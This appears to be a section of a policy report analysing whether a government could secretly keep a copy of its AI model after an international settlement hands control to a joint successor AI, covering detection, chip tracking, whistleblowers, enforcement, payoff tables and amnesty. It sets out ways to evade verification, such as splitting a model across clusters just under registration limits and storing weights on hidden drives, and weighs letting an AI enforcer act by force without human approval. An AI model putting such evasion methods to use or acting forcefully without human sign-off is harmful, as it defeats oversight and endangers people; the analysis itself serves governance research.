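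*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of how much defenders should invest, gives less encouraging results for cheap attacks. In its example with the cheapest attacks, the best plan puts all the extra money into faster response, which cuts the expected time a system spends compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units. When attacks cost twice as much, the attacker still succeeds with a probability of 0.58. A hidden copy would make attacks cheap, so the main worry is damage that happens quickly. A fast response doesn't help much if the intruder destroys a large power transformer in the first minute, since a replacement can take more than two years to arrive.

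The successor would therefore need monitoring software, which it could probably install on important networks within months, and manual controls and spare parts, which would take years to put in place. The threat would then fall to a low level, limited to badly run sites and in-person attacks. An old model's advice may help a saboteur, and the successor's intelligence won't physically stop them.

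A successor can't patch people against persuasion the way it can patch software. A government could use its hidden copy to run thousands of false accounts that argue with a rival's voters. The successor could identify many of the accounts, check claims for anyone who asked, and help websites confirm that users are real people. Most of these defenses are software and might take a year or two to put in place, although people would have to choose to use them. But if there is a limit to how persuasive any argument can be, and the old model is already near it, a more capable successor couldn't argue much better. Rival powers might also forbid a shared AI to take part in either country's politics. The hidden copy would therefore probably keep a fairly large amount of influence that the successor couldn't block, though governments have always been able to get such influence by hiring propagandists.

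### Two threats over ten years

In a made-up example, two such threats each have a strength of 100 on the day of the settlement. One depends on the gap in ability between the copy and the successor, and halves every six months. The other stays at 100 for three years, until the successor's side finishes building a defence that stops 95% of it.

| Years after the settlement | Threat that depends on the gap | Threat that depends on a defence |
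|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 6 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 5 |

Over the ten years, the danger from the threat that depends on the gap adds up to about 72 units, where one unit is a strength of 1 lasting a year. The danger from the threat that depends on a defence adds up to 335 units, 300 of them in the first three years.

If the successor improved twice as fast, the 72 would fall to 36, but the 335 wouldn't change unless the extra ability also sped up construction. Finishing the defence in one year instead of three would cut the 335 to 145. For fixed-threshold harms, the powers would gain more from factories and installers than from a cleverer successor. They could also start building before they destroy their national models, so that part of the three years has passed when the hidden copy becomes the only one left.

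### One copy among many

A hidden copy adds little danger if plenty of other people already have the same ability, but "plenty" has to be a large number. Suppose that any holder of a certain model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. With n other holders, one more copy adds

0.01 × 0.99ⁿ

to the yearly risk.

| Other holders | Yearly risk without the hidden copy | Risk that the copy adds |
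|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 points |
| 500 | 99% | 0.007 points |

If ten others already hold a similar model, one more holder adds almost as much risk as it would without them. For smaller harms that can be repeated, such as hacking hospitals, each new holder adds about the same amount however many there are. Wide availability probably does more to reduce the risk from a hidden copy by forcing the world to build defences. A successor that already has to protect everyone from thousands of people with a similar model has mostly dealt with the hidden copy too.

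A government that could download an equally capable open-weight model would gain nothing from hiding a copy of its own. At present, it would have to wait some months for open-weight models to catch up. But a settlement that stopped new releases would make that wait indefinite, so the hidden copy adds the most danger when the settlement successfully restrains everyone else.

Governments also have experts. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its secret biological weapons programme, without any AI. A hidden copy might add only a little to what a state with such a programme could make. It might still reduce the number of people who have to know about the programme, which would make the programme harder to discover.

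A cheater might not need to keep the model. Before the settlement, it could have its national model search for weaknesses in a rival's systems and record them. The notes would take up far less space than the weights and would need no chips. If the successor's side replaced those systems, the notes would be useless, but a hidden copy could look for new flaws.

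## Whether a hidden copy would be found and answered in time

Good defences could take years to build, and until then the powers would depend on finding a hidden copy before its owner used it. To pass the Cold War test, they might have to detect it and respond within weeks, because a national model already works when its owner hides it. How long detection takes depends on whether inspectors are looking for a data centre, a server room or a hard drive.

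### Heat, power and missing chips

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which its cooling equipment must remove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be to look like any other building. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a site of about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites can use more ordinary equipment, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

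| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres, and some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

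Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones would be much harder to find. The figure is based on one test with satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, inspectors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

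Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Twenty linked clusters might train a large model. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Fewer than twenty factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

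Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. If those were all H100s, they could run 8,000 copies of a model the size of Agent-3.

A single running copy of Agent-3 needs only about 125 H100s, far too few to show up in satellite images or electricity bills. A treaty proposed by MIRI would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, because a cheater might otherwise train a model across many small, unregistered clusters. Under that limit, the cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians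 would have to visit each one. But a cheater who only wanted to run a 10-terabyte model could split it among eight clusters just under the memory limit. Linking them would still be illegal and the model would run slowly, but eight clusters would be much easier to hide than tens of thousands of sites.

A stored file uses no power and needs no supplies. To show that no hidden copy exists, inspectors have to prove a negative, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) identifies as a basic difficulty of all verification. One way around this is to account for a resource whose total is known, such as chips. Every chip that inspectors have counted in a declared data centre can't be in a hidden room. This doesn't work for files, because there is no fixed number of copies.

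Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources for a shared goal are quite verifiable even today. That is encouraging for building a joint successor, since each power can see what the other contributes, but neither can tell from this what the other kept back.

The powers could make copying less useful if they acted early enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility of encrypting a model's weights so that only chips with built-in monitoring can decrypt them. A copied file would then be useless on any other chip. But both powers would have to adopt this before they trained the models, and each would have to trust that the other had never held an unencrypted version. Baker and colleagues also warn that the necessary chip security still has serious unsolved problems.

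### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The technology works best on chips that inspectors already know about, so finding a hidden copy would depend heavily on people.

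A large AI project involves many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. A covert project would also need builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants, some of whom would notice something strange. One reader of *AI 2040* guessed that spies would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a secret project with 100,000 chips if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry.

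However, Baker and colleagues claim only that their six layers could cover projects that use thousands of chips for months. They doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably detect small-scale use of an advanced model, because so few people need to know about it. Automation could create the same problem for bigger projects, which might eventually need only some managers and maintenance workers. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to report violations too, but a government that hides a model can presumably also retrain it not to report them.

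They suggest practical ways to protect human whistleblowers. Every employee could visit the inspectors in person for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell from the visits who had reported something. Inspectors could pay rewards, but only for reports they had confirmed. These measures work best if the inspectors know whom to invite, but the custodian of a hidden drive might be a junior officer who has never worked in AI.

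Spies can look for a hidden copy without the government's permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications insecure. But the article also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a spy will operate. A government could use its hidden copy for this, which might be one of the copy's more valuable uses.

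A simple formula shows why numbers matter. If each of n people has the same independent chance u of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If u, the chance that any one person exposes the copy in a year, is 0.1%, two custodians have a 0.2% chance of exposing it that year, twenty have a 2% chance, and 500 people have a 39% chance.

### What a yearly chance adds up to

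If the chance of discovery is p each year, the chance of discovery within t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

| Chance each year | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | 99.9% |

A 10% yearly chance of detection would expose most hidden copies within ten years. That would strongly deter a government that wanted to keep a copy for decades, but it would offer little protection against one that planned to use its copy soon, which would have a 90% chance of getting through the first year. Even twenty years of searching would probably not uncover a file with two loyal custodians.

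The yearly chance of discovery wouldn't stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and doubles every year as the joint successor gets better at searching. The chance of discovery within six years is then about 51%, compared with 6% if the yearly chance stays at 1%. Such a rise is plausible for a running copy, which uses chips and electricity and has some effect on the world. But if the copy is on a drive in a safe, even a brilliant investigator could learn about it only from old records and the people who know about it.

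A reliable lie detector would therefore help a great deal, if the successor could develop one and governments let it question their officials. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

Concealment could improve as well. Scher and Thiergart note that security experts now plan for attacks by the equivalent of about 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion. Once AIs match human experts, a government's most important operations might use 100,000 of them, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's verification methods would hold up. A hidden copy on a hundred or so chips couldn't do that much work. But before the settlement, its owner would have had whole data centres to run the national model on, and the model could have planned the hiding place, prepared false records and chosen the custodians.

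In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom was unsure whether advanced AI would make treaties between AI powers easier to monitor. Inspectors would have better tools, but more of the forbidden work would happen inside computers and leave little physical trace. A joint successor improves on the situation he described in one respect, because the AI best able to search for violations no longer belongs to either side.

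### Biopreparat

Large groups can keep a secret for a long time. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and production of germ weapons. About a year later, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug companies and institutes that secretly worked on such weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security, according to Harack and colleagues. The United States and Britain considered germ weapons less useful than chemical ones, and both had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Effective inspections would also have exposed the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies.

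In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government was suspicious and said so publicly the next year, but it couldn't prove anything, and some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain complained privately to Gorbachev. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Western inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

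It took about 16 years for a senior insider to reveal a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. If it had 30,000 staff, one such defection in 16 years implies that each person had about a two in a million chance of exposing it in any given year. That is about 500 times lower than the 0.1% in the earlier example. At that rate, ten custodians could keep a hidden drive secret almost indefinitely.

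This case is probably too pessimistic a guide to an AI settlement, because most of the staff knew only about their own part of the work, few could travel abroad, and no inspector ever interviewed them. But it does show that leaks don't increase reliably with the number of people involved, and that even evidence as dramatic as an anthrax outbreak may not settle an argument when the suspect has a plausible story and inspectors can't visit.

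### Destroying each other's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how anyone should respond to a violation, and neither does most work on verification. *AI 2040* is an exception. In its plan, the United States builds almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted permission to continue. If either country cheats, the other wipes out its computing power.

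Forethought doubts that this would work, partly because detection might be too slow. An intelligence explosion on the huge data centres of the 2030s might take only days, and inspectors might need several days to notice it. The cheater could also copy its weights and research elsewhere just before the bombing, which would leave a hidden copy in the hands of a government that has already broken its word.

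Destroying the chips quickly is also difficult. A cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Adding more countries makes this harder. If Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, neither country can stop Europe alone.

Forethought is most worried that governments would choose not to respond. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking each other with nuclear weapons would here stop them from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to bomb American data centres because the United States would then bomb Chinese ones. And because robots could soon rebuild the data centres, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and much of its other industry.

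The wronged side might even end up further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has 20% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 35%. If both countries destroyed everything but their stored reserves, China would go from a little over half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. A Chinese leader who didn't think AI was very dangerous would have little reason to carry out the destruction.

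### The joint successor as enforcer

Forethought's critique is about two countries policing each other, so applying it to a joint successor is an extrapolation. Detection would improve most on the successor's own chips, where it could detect a cheater loading a hidden copy almost immediately because it would lose some of its computing power. It would have no such advantage in finding a separate server room.

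Stopping a cheater by force would become much less destructive. There would be no need to bomb the declared data centres, because the cheater would no longer control them. A police raid could deal with a room containing 125 chips, if the police could get in. But afterwards the police would know only that this room was no longer a threat, since the owner could have another drive elsewhere and could buy or steal more chips.

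The willingness to respond should improve too, because there is so little to lose by responding. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval, so that frightened politicians can't back out. The joint successor would be an obvious candidate. It would also have milder options that two rival governments lack. A country that relies on the successor to run its ports and hospitals would find it hard to refuse an inspection if the successor could reduce some less vital service until the country agreed.

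The main problem with automatic force is false alarms. The world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts. Suppose the successor checks 20,000 of them, one of which contains a hidden copy, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it always flags the site with the copy, it will flag about 201 sites, 200 of them wrongly. Inspectors could visit all 201 in a few weeks, but bombing them would be a disaster. A flagged site would be more likely than not to contain the copy only if the successor wrongly flagged fewer than one in 20,000 of the other sites.

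False alarms are another reason to require human approval before the successor uses force. Baker and colleagues list milder steps to try first. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand access that the agreement would not normally allow. In an emergency, they could have the suspect's declared computers switched off during the investigation, though that would not stop a copy running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement, to prevent abuse. If the cheater is one of those parties, it must not have a veto.

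The powers can also prepare for a hidden copy without finding it. Each could give the successor a sealed copy of its old model before destroying the rest, and the successor could test what that model can do. This would shorten the response to an attack even if detection never improved. Supporters of an international halt to AI have considered a similar approach, in which a closely supervised project imitates what a secret one might achieve. The powers in a settlement would find this easier because they would know which model the other side might have kept.

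### When both sides keep a copy

Each power has to decide whether to destroy its last copy without knowing what the other will do. In the made-up example below, each power gets 10 if both destroy their copies and the settlement lasts. If only one keeps a private copy, that power gains 1 because the copy is insurance, and the other loses 3 because of the danger of threats and attacks. If both keep copies, they partly deter each other, and each gets 9.

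| A's payoff, then B's | B destroys its copy | B keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **A destroys its copy** | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| **A keeps a copy** | 11, 7 | 9, 9 |

If there is no chance of discovery, both sides keep copies, because each does better with one whatever the other does. Both would prefer that neither had a copy, but the settlement can survive this quite well because each side's payoff is 9, close to the 10 it would get if neither had one. Each side may even suspect the other without wanting to know for certain.

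Now suppose that inspectors have a chance q of finding any given copy during the first ten years, and that a discovery ends the settlement and leaves each side with 4. A power that keeps a copy while the other destroys its own can expect

11(1 − q) + 4q = 11 − 7q

This is better than 10 only if q is below one in seven, or about 14%. If the other side has kept a copy, destroying one's own is less attractive because the settlement may collapse anyway, so keeping it is better as long as q is below 40%.

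| Chance of finding a copy in ten years | Roughly equal to a yearly chance of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Less than 1.5% | Both keep copies |
| 14% to 40% | 1.5% to 5% | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 40% | More than 5% | Both destroy their copies |

With these payoffs, a 10% yearly chance of discovery would easily deter a covert project, but a 0.1% chance wouldn't deter anyone from keeping a file. In the middle range, either both powers or neither could end up keeping a copy, so a credible rumour that one had kept a copy might lead the other to do the same.

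If each side has one hidden copy and the yearly chance of finding each copy is 1%, there is a 33% chance that inspectors will find at least one within twenty years. The discovery would end the settlement, even if the copy had never been used. In the example, each side loses at least 5 from the collapse, far more than the copy was worth.

The damage from discovering a stored copy would depend partly on what else the discovery led A to suspect. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B has a covert project, and that any government with such a project would also have kept a stored copy. Inspectors then find a stored copy in B's territory. If A believed that only 2% of governments without a covert project would keep a copy, the chance that B has one rises from 5% to 72%. If A believed that 20% would, it rises to 21%. If A believed that all of them would, it stays at 5%, because A has learned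 nothing new.

A militarily trivial copy is therefore most likely to destroy the settlement when both governments have publicly declared that no copies exist and believe each other. It does less harm when both privately expected some hedging. The Biological Weapons Convention survived the exposure of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, which was a far larger violation than one hidden copy. It survived largely because no country's security had depended on Soviet compliance. Two powers that had given up their own AI would have much more reason to panic, because each one's security would depend on the other's compliance.

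Deterrence also depends on the punishment. If the powers decide in advance to forgive discovered copies, the settlement is safer but cheating is more tempting. In the example, a cheater who still gets 9 after discovery will keep a copy unless q is above 50%. A better arrangement would punish the cheater severely without ending the settlement, for instance by giving part of its share of the successor's resources to the other side. If this left the cheater with 4 and the wronged power with 10, it would deter a lone cheater just as well as collapse does. Harack and colleagues add that quick detection makes cooperation easier even between impatient governments, because a cheater has less time to profit before punishment begins.

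### Amnesty for late disclosure

A government might keep a copy in the frightening first months and later regret it. It could most simply wipe the drive and tell nobody, but someone who had guarded the copy might talk years later, when the government could no longer prove that the copy had been destroyed. An amnesty would let the government hand over the drive and the records while witnesses could still confirm its story.

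Libya offers some precedent for this. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas, but Muammar Gaddafi's government hid some artillery shells filled with the gas. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities declared the shells, and international inspectors checked them and oversaw their destruction. The convention survived without difficulty. New leaders are the most likely to reveal such secrets, since they can blame their predecessors.

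An amnesty makes hiding a copy less risky, because a government can keep one through the dangerous early period and confess later without penalty. A short amnesty avoids this problem, but few governments would use it because it would end while the copy was still most valuable. One compromise is a penalty for late confession that grows each year but always stays well below the penalty for getting caught. New governments could get a fresh period of full amnesty, and individual custodians could get permanent protection and a reward.

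The other side would still wonder whether the owner had kept a second drive. Inspectors could reduce that risk by interviewing everyone who had handled the first one, and the amnesty could become void if another turned up. Neither power would want to be the only one to confess, so both could submit sealed statements on the same day each year, and the successor could open them at the same time. If both admitted to having a copy, they could destroy the two drives together.
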